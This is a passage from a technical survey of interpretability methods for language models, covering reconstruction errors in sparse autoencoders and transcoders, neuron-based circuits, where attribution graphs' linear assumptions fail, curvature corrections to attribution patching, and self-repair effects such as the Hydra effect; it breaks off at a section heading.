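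Engels and colleagues suspect that the other half is a different kind of error, some of which the SAE itself may introduce. They also found that larger SAEs have high error on mostly the same contexts as smaller ones, so training a somewhat larger dictionary may not help much with a prompt that has many error nodes.

Reconstruction errors can also disturb a model's predictions much more than random noise of the same size. Engels and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Gurnee (2024) replaced activations with either SAE reconstructions or random points equally far from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much, as measured by KL divergence.

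Researchers have also ablated SAE errors directly, in exploratory experiments on Gemma-2 2B. The model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb when a relative clause separated the verb from its subject. The researchers replaced the residual-stream errors on the last token before the verb with their averages, in all but the final two layers. On a scale where 1 is the model's usual preference for the correct verb and 0 is its preference when everything is replaced with averages, the score fell to 0.13. Restoring the original values of about 25 features around layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

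The simplest reading is that those features depend on errors in earlier layers. A graph that holds the errors constant would then leave out any effect that reaches the features through those errors. The contents of the errors are less clear. They may include intermediate steps of a feature the model builds over several layers, or ordinary features the SAEs never learned. Some of the damage may also come from the ablation pushing the model into an unnatural state.

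The importance of the errors varied with depth. Replacing the errors in a few neighbouring early layers left the score between 0.8 and 1, while replacing those in layers 11 to 18 together lowered it to about 0.3. Later components may have compensated for some of these replacements, so the figures could understate how much the model uses the errors.

### How SAE errors differ from transcoder errors

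These results don't carry over directly to attribution graphs built from transcoders. A residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct everything in the stream, including what earlier layers wrote. If every SAE lacks a feature for some concept, the same missing information can appear in the errors of a dozen consecutive layers. A transcoder error covers only what one MLP layer adds. Because it represents missing computation, its response to changes in the MLP's input matters most.

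*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured something close to this by comparing the Jacobians of an MLP and its transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes for a tiny change in each input number. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3.

The error is the MLP's output minus the transcoder's, so its Jacobian is the difference between their Jacobians. If the transcoder's Jacobian is r times as large as the MLP's, then

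(size of the error's Jacobian)² / (size of the MLP's Jacobian)² = 1 + r² − 2r × 0.3

This is at least 0.91 for any r. Averaged over all directions of change, the error that the graph treats as constant responds almost as strongly as the MLP.

That average probably exaggerates the problem for real interventions, because it weights every direction equally and most directions may rarely matter on actual text. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked only at tiny changes and did not test interventions. Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after a disturbance, which seems to conflict with Shabalin and Piotrowski's figure. But the residual stream carries the original disturbance forward unchanged in both models, which guarantees some agreement however the MLPs respond.

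### Graphs built from the model's own neurons

One response to these problems is to use the MLP's own neurons as nodes instead of a learned dictionary. Nothing is then reconstructed, so there is no reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such graphs can be small enough to use.

They traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of sentence in which the verb has to agree with its subject. To test a circuit, they replaced every neuron outside it with its average activation, then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form survived:

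faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing)

"Nothing" here means every neuron has its average value. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on held-out sentences. Replacing those neurons instead of the others removed nearly all the preference. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP's outputs instead of the neurons inside it. Circuits built from the outputs needed to be about 100 times larger.

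Arora and colleagues also tested the edges, starting from 1,000 neurons and keeping about 100,000 of the strongest edges, and reached a faithfulness of over 80%. They removed a neuron only when it had no incoming or no outgoing edges left, so the test mainly shows that the edges pick out the right neurons. It doesn't establish that an edge's weight matches the effect of ablating its source.

They then repeated the Dallas case study in the chat version of the model. They found 257 important neurons by tracing, picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Changing the activations of five groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the sixth group, which represented the concept of a state, did not alter the top answer. Dictionary error cannot explain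 that result, but the result contradicts the graph only if the graph implied an effect large enough to change the answer.

Neuron graphs lose some accuracy in other places. Arora and colleagues still freeze attention patterns and normalization when they compute edges, and they also freeze part of each neuron. A neuron in this model multiplies two linear projections of its input, one of which first passes through a smooth gate, and the edges treat the gate's scaling as a constant. A transcoder feature replaces that nonlinear step with its own, while a neuron graph makes a new approximation of it for each prompt. The edges can therefore mispredict the effect of a large change even though nothing is missing from the graph on the original prompt.

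Graphs built from neurons are also harder to read. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they excluded 12 neurons by hand. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones mix more meanings. When they tested specific two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did.

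A graph with every neuron has a replacement score of 1, but making it readable requires leaving neurons out, which leaves part of the computation unexplained. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only 10 to 100 neurons per token, the score fell below that of Google's Gemma Scope transcoders with the same number of active features. Other transcoders did no better than the neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction to the output of the remaining neurons. Replacing the MLPs with these corrected neurons changed the model's predictions less than replacing them with transcoders did, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct apparently has little effect on the model's behaviour, which is another reason not to judge a graph by its reconstruction error alone.

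An analyst can measure how each neuron left out of a graph responds to an intervention and add the important ones back. A transcoder's error node doesn't allow this because it is a single vector for each layer and token, with no parts to examine.

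## When does treating the model as linear give the wrong answer?

Even with an error-free transcoder, an attribution graph could mispredict the effect of a large intervention, because each edge is based on a rate measured at a single point. In the invented example, C's preactivation rises by 1.5 for each unit of A. The graph's prediction holds only while that rate, and the response of everything downstream, stays the same as A changes. Thresholds, silent features, normalization and other inputs can all change the rate or the downstream response.

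### A feature that switches off can fall no further

In the invented example, C's preactivation is 1.5 times A's activation, plus 1.5 from C's other inputs. C switches off when this total drops to its threshold of 1, which happens when A falls to about −0.33. Before the intervention, C adds 3.6 to the logit, so changing A can remove at most 3.6 through C, but the graph's linear arithmetic can predict a larger drop.

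| Activation of A (invented example) | C's preactivation | C's activation | Fall in the logit by adding edges | Fall in the logit with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| −2 | −1.5 | 0 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| −10 | −13.5 | 0 | 14.4 | 3.6 |

Linear extrapolation overstates the fall by a third when A is −2. It understates the fall when A is −0.5, because C's activation drops from 1 to 0 at the threshold instead of shrinking gradually.

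The last two rows correspond to multiplying A by −1 and by −5. With the threshold, both have the same effect, whereas with a linear response the second effect would be three times the first. An effect that levels off like this doesn't show that the edge from A to C is wrong. The level it reaches is still informative, because it should match C's original contribution.

The local replacement model keeps C's threshold, so it reproduces this limit. In the underlying model, MLP neurons perform the computation that C approximates, and their activation functions are usually smooth curves that flatten out for negative inputs. The true effect should also level off, but probably more gradually and not at exactly 3.6.

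*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) discusses this problem for linear estimates of interventions in general. If an intervention pushes a component into a flat part of its curve, a linear estimate exaggerates the component's importance. Nanda considers that error tolerable because an analyst who follows up with a real intervention will discover it. The opposite error is worse, because the linear estimate is close to zero and the analyst has no reason to investigate the component. This happens when a component starts in a flat part of its curve and the intervention pushes it out.

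### Features that were silent on the prompt

When a transcoder feature is below its threshold, its activation is zero, small changes to its input have no effect, and the graph leaves it out. But the model's answer may depend on the feature staying inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues describe such a case in Haiku. The model has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar people or for questions with known answers. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits both them and the suppression that keeps them inactive. Suppressing the Michael Jordan features could therefore activate the "can't answer" features, and the analyst couldn't predict this from the graph.

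Suppose in the invented example that a feature N receives 3 units from sources that are always present and loses 2 for each unit of A. N has a threshold of 1, and each unit of its activation lowers the logit by 0.5. With A at 2, N's preactivation is −1, so it is inactive. Ablating A raises N's preactivation to 3 and activates it, which lowers the logit by another 1.5. The logit falls by 3.9 in total instead of the predicted 2.4. Halving A would raise N's preactivation only to its threshold, so N would stay inactive and the result would match the graph's prediction exactly.

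If N raised the logit instead, it would partly cancel the effect of the ablation. Dormant features like N are one way a model can restore its output after damage.

To find the "can't answer" features, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one about a known entity such as Michael Jordan and the other about an invented one such as "Michael Batkin". They looked at features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This works well if the analyst can guess what kind of contrast matters. Once the analyst has a candidate feature, they can add its incoming edges to the graph as they would for any active feature. However, attribution graphs are useful in large part because they can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of, and relying on the analyst's guess loses some of that benefit.

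A less guided option is to ablate features and record which inactive ones become active. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this but leave it to future work, and they describe such features as "one ablation away" from being active. Researchers can run this search on the local replacement model, because its features respond to an intervention even if they were inactive on the prompt. The search can't find features that the transcoder never learned.

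The largest Haiku CLT has 30 million features. If an intervention switched on just one in 100,000 of them, it would add about 300 active features, more than are normally active on a token.

Looking across many prompts instead of one can still miss inhibitory connections. The weights between features include many large connections that have no effect in practice because the two features are never active together. Researchers filter these out by keeping only connections between features that are often active together. But if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are rarely or never active together, so the filter also removes the inhibitory connections an analyst would need.

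### Dividing by the size of the stream

Normalization affects every feature in a layer at once. Leaving out constant factors and the subtraction of the mean that some models perform, a feature with encoder vector u reads this from a residual stream x:

reading = u · x / n, where n is the length of x

An intervention adds some vector δ to the stream, and its length becomes n′. The two models then give different readings:

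local replacement model: u · (x + δ) / n

underlying model: u · (x + δ) / n′

The underlying model's reading is n/n′ times the replacement model's, and this factor is the same for every feature that reads from that position and layer. A larger stream therefore weakens the readings of all these features, and a smaller one strengthens them, even for features with no edge from the one the analyst changed.

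In the invented example, suppose that A's contribution makes up much of the stream at the final token, and that ablating A shortens the stream by 20%. Every remaining reading then grows by a factor of 1.25. C's other inputs now supply 1.875 instead of 1.5, so the logit falls by 2.1 instead of 2.4. Other features on that token also become 25% stronger, which an analyst could easily mistake for inhibitory connections missing from the graph.

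The direction of the change also matters. If δ points the same way as the stream, it only makes the stream longer. Normalization cancels that change in the underlying model, but the replacement model includes it in full. A small δ at right angles to the stream barely affects its length, so freezing the denominator does no harm. Nanda points out that two unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so freezing the denominator should be harmless for most small interventions. In tests on GPT-2, linear estimates worked well for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but badly for replacing the whole residual stream, even near the end of the network, where little computation remains. Nanda attributes much of this failure to normalization.

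Treating the model as linear gives the wrong answer for large changes, even when they are at right angles to the stream. The table compares the change in the normalized stream in the two models, calculated from the formulas above.

| Length of δ compared with the stream | Cosine similarity of the two changes | Replacement model overstates the size by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
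| 1 | 0.92 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 7.5 |

As δ grows, the cosine never drops below about 0.71, but the error in size grows without limit. Freezing the denominator can therefore get the direction roughly right and the size badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the two models layer by layer.

The error also compounds. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, apparently because layers write new information at a larger scale so that it outweighs the old. Information that later layers need must therefore be amplified repeatedly. In the underlying model, amplifying a disturbance also increases the norm of the residual stream, which weakens the disturbance's effect on the next layer, but the replacement model leaves out this weakening.

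For example, suppose a stream has length 10, a perpendicular disturbance has length 5 (both invented), and each layer reads the disturbance and adds half as much again in the same direction. With frozen denominators, the disturbance grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer and reaches 288 after ten layers. If each layer instead divides by the current length of the stream, it can add at most 5, and the disturbance reaches only 46. The linear prediction gets the direction right but makes the disturbance about six times too large.

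This arithmetic makes Ameisen and colleagues' suspicion about the frozen denominators plausible. It doesn't show how much of the error comes from normalization, because a transcoder that responds too strongly to a disturbance would also produce effects that are too large. Nanda thinks treating the denominators as constants is reasonable as long as the model doesn't use normalization to compute anything, but considers it an open question whether models do.

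### When a feature needs both of its inputs

An edge describes the effect of changing one source while everything else stays fixed, but some features respond only to a combination of sources. For instance, the "_6 + _9" feature in Haiku's addition graph adds up its inputs, and neither number alone takes it over its threshold.

Suppose that in the invented example a second source, G, also supplies 3 to C, and C's threshold is 5 instead of 1. C starts at 7.5 and contributes 6 to the logit.

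| Intervention (invented example) | C's preactivation | Fall in the logit by adding edges | Fall in the logit with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 4.5 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Ablate G | 4.5 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Ablate both | 1.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

Either ablation alone causes a fall of 6, the same as both together. An analyst who measured the two effects separately and added them would expect the joint ablation to cause a fall of 12. Predictions based on the edges are too small instead, especially for the single ablations.

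Suppression can produce the reverse pattern. Suppose A and a twin feature both suppress N, which is inactive with a preactivation of −5. Ablating either one raises the preactivation only to −1, so N stays inactive, but ablating both activates it. The separate effects on N's activation sum to zero, so an analyst who tested features one at a time would conclude that N plays no part.

A Taylor expansion gives a general way to describe such interactions when the function is smooth. For an output f that depends on two quantities x and y, the change in f when they change by δx and δy is approximately

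f_x δx + f_y δy + ½ f_xx δx² + ½ f_yy δy² + f_xy δx δy

The subscripts stand for derivatives. The first two terms are the linear prediction. The two squared terms correct for the curvature of f in each quantity alone, and the last term is the interaction, which is zero unless both quantities change.

A simple example is a product, f = xy, with x = 2 and y = 3. Removing x, y or both lowers f from 6 to 0. The linear term for each removal is −6, so the linear approximation predicts that removing both lowers f by 12. Adding the interaction term, (−2) × (−3) = 6, reduces the predicted fall to the correct value of 6.

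Transformers contain many such products, both in attention and in gated MLPs, and an attribution method has to decide how to divide each result between the inputs. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds and labels neuron graphs automatically, halves the gradient at each of these multiplications. In the example, x and y would then get 3 each, which adds up to the full 6. But removing either one takes away 6, so each share is half the effect of the matching ablation. With full gradients, x and y get 6 each, which matches the ablations but adds up to 12. No pair of numbers can match both ablations and also add up to 6, so this kind of mismatch comes from describing a product with separate edges.

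### Measuring and correcting the curvature

Researchers have studied the curvature problem most closely for attribution patching, which Nanda introduced as a fast approximation to activation patching. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in the output, which takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

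Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out when these estimates fail. If g is the gradient and δ the change in activation, then

true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives of the output. Its middle term depends on the whole network downstream of the component. Zhang and Wang found that, across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature made them far worse.

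Their reliability score is the size of the middle term divided by the size of the linear estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

A score near zero means curvature barely matters, and a score near 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ and L bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the path. If α is this bound on the remainder divided by the middle term, and α is below 1, the relative error lies between (1 − α) and (1 + α) times the score. In practice L has to be estimated. Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points along the path, and the bound on the remainder held in 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

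The correction needs only the product Hδ, not the full Hessian, which would be impossible to write out for a large model. Differentiating g · δ once more gives that product, and the whole calculation takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K².

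They tested this on models from five families, with up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model has to work out which of two people receives something, and in the facts task, it completes ordinary factual statements.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
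|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On the names task, five steps removed most of the error in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, the changes were too large for a single step, which overshot and doubled the error.

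For a smooth function, enough steps must eventually recover the true effect, but on the facts task, going from one step to five made almost no difference in Gemma-2-9B. Ordinary curvature therefore doesn't seem to account for most of the error there. The output may change very sharply somewhere along the path, or the estimates and the measured effects may differ in some other way.

Patching a GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.765. The gradient estimate is 0.174, which ranks the head 27th instead of 7th. Adding the curvature term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score of 1.32 correctly marks the gradient estimate as suspect but understates its error, which is 3.4 times the estimate.

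The score also flags many components whose estimates are fine. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. Many of the false alarms and misses involve tiny changes or effects, and leaving out the quarter of components with the smallest changes or effects made the score much more accurate.

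### What carries over to attribution graphs

Zhang and Wang studied gradient estimates of patching, mostly for attention heads and neurons, and did not test the edges of attribution graphs. Some of their findings are still relevant to transcoder features.

In Pythia-410M, gradient estimates had a median error of 35% for changes to a neuron's input, but only 4% for changes to its output. A change to the input has to pass through the neuron's own nonlinearity, while a change to the output goes straight into the residual stream. Changing a transcoder feature's activation also acts on an output, so curvature should be a modest problem for ordinary ablations. Negative steering at several times the original value is a much larger change and may produce larger errors.

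An experiment on sparse autoencoder features supports the same conclusion. Zhang and Wang split GPT-2's residual stream into features at two layers and estimated the effect of about 2,500 features per layer on the names task. The gradient estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the measured effects. The curvature correction reduced the remaining average error by more than 80%, but that error was already small.

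That near-perfect correlation is much higher than attribution graphs achieve, although the tests aren't equivalent. The experiment measured effects on the output instead of on other features, in one small model, and a few large effects can dominate a Pearson correlation. Still, the result suggests that the curved response to a single ablation is not the main reason the graphs fail. Attribution patching takes its gradient through the real model, including the attention patterns, normalization and MLPs. An attribution graph takes its rates from the local replacement model, which freezes or replaces all three. Those rates can be wrong even for a tiny intervention, and adding a second-order term would not correct them.

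The correction also can't come from the graph or the local replacement model. Between thresholds, that model is linear, so its second derivatives are zero and every edge would get a perfect reliability score. In the invented example, the predicted fall from setting A to −2 would still be 4.8. Taking small steps only partly helps. Five steps give a fall of about 2.9, and finer steps converge on 2.8 instead of 3.6, because the slopes don't capture C's sudden drop from 1 to 0. An analyst has to run the intervention to see the effect of a threshold, and differentiate the underlying model to see its curvature. Zhang and Wang leave the extra nonlinearity of feature encoders to future work.

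Zhang and Wang's correction also leaves out interactions between features. It handles each component separately, on the assumption that the analyst patches one at a time. Patching several together adds a term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for every pair, and the number of calculations needed to measure all these terms grows with the square of the number of components. Most case studies of attribution graphs intervene on whole supernodes, so they would need these terms.

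Interactions between features are easier to compute within one chosen supernode. If its features write to the same layer and token, changing them together adds a single vector to the residual stream. One Hessian-vector product along that vector includes all the interactions within the group, but doesn't separate them by feature pair.

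## Do other pathways make up for what was removed?

Ablating a feature can leave the output almost unchanged because other parts of the model supply what the feature supplied. Whether this contradicts the attribution graph depends on what those parts were doing before the ablation. If they were active and contributing separately to the output, the graph includes them and its prediction already accounts for them. If they were active but redundant, because either source alone would have been enough, the graph includes both but overstates the effect of removing one. If they were inactive until the ablation, the graph omits them.

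### Parallel paths

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completes with "basketball" at 65% probability. The graph has two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities, passes through features related to basketball, and raises the logit of "basketball" and lowers that of "football".

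If the two paths are parallel, ablating one should leave the other mostly intact. Ablating either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a comparatively small effect on the other group of features, as the graph implied.

Gemma-2 2B's graph for the Dallas prompt also has parallel paths. The joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describes "shortcut" paths straight from Dallas to Austin, alongside the path through Texas. If an analyst suppressed the Texas features and the model still answered "Austin", the path through Texas could still be real. In the invented example, ablating A lowers the answer's logit by 2.4. If other active paths had put that logit 4 above its nearest rival, it would still lead by 1.6, as the graph predicts. This looks like compensation only if the analyst checks the answer but not the logit.

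### Either cause would be enough

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard example to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock would have been enough, so removing one at a time makes it look as if neither mattered. Similarly, two neurons might each push a third close to a plateau, where further input hardly changes its activation. Ablating only one of the two would then have little effect on the third.

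Suppose A supplies only half of the 3 units in the invented example, and a second source, G, supplies the other 1.5. The graph predicts that ablating either one lowers the logit by 1.2 and ablating both lowers it by 2.4. But the MLP that C approximates might respond fully to either input alone. Ablating one source would then leave the logit unchanged, while ablating both would lower it by 2.4.

A null result therefore doesn't show that the edge from A to C is false, because A was active and did feed C. The graph's prediction for removing A was wrong because it added the two contributions together. A transcoder feature represents this kind of redundancy poorly, because above its threshold its activation keeps rising in step with its input without leveling off.

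Mueller's argument is a stronger objection to methods that build a circuit by ablating one component at a time, because they would leave out both A and G. An attribution graph includes both, since its edges come from activations and weights. The problem arises only when an analyst tests the edges one by one. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

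### A backup that starts out silent

In another variation of the invented example, a feature D has a threshold of 1 and writes to the answer's logit with weight 1. A inhibits D, lowering its preactivation by 1 to 0.8, so D is inactive and has no node in the graph. Ablating A raises D's preactivation to 1.8, and D adds 1.8 to the logit. The loss through C is still 2.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6.

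The predicted fall is four times too large, even though every edge in this graph is correct. Mueller calls this preemption. In the standard example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle, but Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later if hers had not.

Testing D on its own doesn't help, because ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves this more generally. In the undamaged model, a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so no score based on those quantities can tell them apart.

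The proof concerns scores for individual units, but A's inhibition of D is a property of the pair, so ablating A in the local replacement model can still reveal D.

### The Hydra effect

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help copy "Mary" to the output. When Gong and colleagues ablated all three, the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name fell from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads, which Wang and colleagues had documented earlier, roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

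McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is how much the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer if nothing else changes. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, let the rest of the model respond, and measured how far the logit fell.

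For most layers and prompts, replacing a layer's output did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would. At least as much damage would be expected, because later layers also lose an input they may need. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less.

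These two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line relation between a layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training. Researchers had suspected that models learn backups from dropout.

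### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B and a million tokens from The Pile, the dataset that Pythia was trained on. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text and calculated:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

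If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. In some cases, the logit of the correct token rose after the ablation.

Part of this repair comes from the final normalization instead of another pathway, because removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream. If S and S′ are the denominators before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, then

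change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 (all invented), the logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in the denominator offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, normalization made up for about 30% of that effect on average, across many layers. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough, because individual percentages were often extreme and had to be capped between 0 and 100. They recommend freezing the normalization denominators during ablations or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most. Zero ablation should be less of a problem for transcoder features than for attention heads, because most features are already at zero on most tokens.

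### How much of this contradicts an attribution graph?

Both studies measure self-repair against a component's direct effect. An attribution graph also includes indirect paths, so it can correctly predict some of what these studies count as repair.

Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later component that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair. But if both components are active features and the transcoder has learned the connection between them, the graph contains a positive path worth x and a negative path worth 0.7x. Their sum correctly predicts the fall of 0.3x. An analyst who looked only at the direct edge would expect a fall of x.

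This kind of repair, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, seems to be common. For one attention head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible varied between prompts. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens.

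Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from opposition already present before the ablation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' values in steps, from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite verdict. At each step, they measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict.

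A backup that switches on would contribute a constant amount until the neurons passed some point, and then contribute more. Instead, the contributions of 68 units followed a roughly straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × λ

λ is 1 when the neurons have their normal values and −1 when they have the opposite ones. γ was negative in 52 of the units, so those units' support for the verdict grew as the neurons' support weakened. The lines predicted the results at intermediate settings that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

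If this holds generally, it supports the use of attribution graphs, because their edges can represent a steady linear response. But the evidence comes from a single task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. That sample could easily miss a unit like D, which does nothing until an ablation releases it.

In the later study, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, compared with 30% in the earlier one. The figures are compatible because they measure different things. Removing an attention head's output usually reduces the residual stream's norm, but swapping a neuron's value for its value on an opposite statement doesn't necessarily do so.

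The backup heads in GPT-2 small also fit the linear account fairly well. Unlike D, which is silent before ablation, they already contributed 0.57, and Gong and colleagues found that their response grew as more of the three main heads were removed. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in this circuit, and seven followed the straight-line relation, all with a negative γ.

### Corrections between neighbouring layers

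Later layers partly reverse earlier ones even without an intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the contributions of adjacent layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

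Ablating a feature therefore also removes part of the correction that later layers make to it. Suppose a feature adds 1 unit to the residual stream and the next layer subtracts 0.3 in response. Ablating the feature then reduces the stream by only 0.7. The graph predicts this if transcoder features represent the correction, but if the correction is part of an error node, the graph holds it constant and predicts a reduction of 1.

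Patrawala and colleagues didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't be the reason for the backup heads there.

### Evidence from transcoder features

McGrath and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether features also show a Hydra effect. There is little evidence on this, because the experiments above removed layers, attention heads or the model's own neurons rather than features.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports in an appendix that the model's outputs were "quite robust" to ablating the transcoder features with the highest activations. The researchers could identify groups of features with a causal role for only seven words, including "dog", "run" and "love".

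Backups could explain this, but so could two simpler possibilities. The ablation may have removed only some of the many features that share a role, or the most active features may have had little influence on the output. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The tests by Ameisen and colleagues also leave open whether other pathways make up for what was removed. Ablating high-influence features usually had more than a negligible effect, which suggests that complete compensation is rare. But constrained patching would have stopped any backup mechanisms in the patched layers from responding to the ablation.

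### When each step holds but the chain does not

Mueller also argues that causal dependence can hold at each step of a chain without holding between the first event and the last. In a well-known example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of it, and the hiker survives because of ducking. But the hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger.

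The boulder affects survival in two ways that cancel out. In the invented example, A raises the logit by 2.4 through C. If A also activates a feature that lowers the logit by 2.4, ablating A leaves the logit unchanged, even though A raises C and C raises the logit. Adding up the signed paths predicts this correctly, but A would still rank as important by influence.

Chains can also fail when a change is too small to matter further along. If A supplies a tenth of C's input, removing C might change the model's answer while removing A does not. So confirming that A affects C and that C affects the answer doesn't confirm that A affects the answer.

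Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which the inference is safe. In a chain of three variables, for example, it is safe if every path from the first to the last passes through the middle one, and the first can set the middle one to any of its possible values. Features in a network will rarely meet these conditions, because the number of paths between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Mueller therefore recommends treating each edge as a claim about only the two nodes it connects.

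An edge can also be informative even if its source has no measurable effect on the output. Earlier researchers traced how the small model Pythia-70M continues numbered lists, keeping only the features that affected its answer. Their circuit contained a feature for "the next number" in layer 3 with nothing feeding into it. Mueller traced that feature instead of the answer. In the new circuit, features for individual numbers fed features for lists of numbers, and then features for increasing sequences.

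### Removing and restoring two causes

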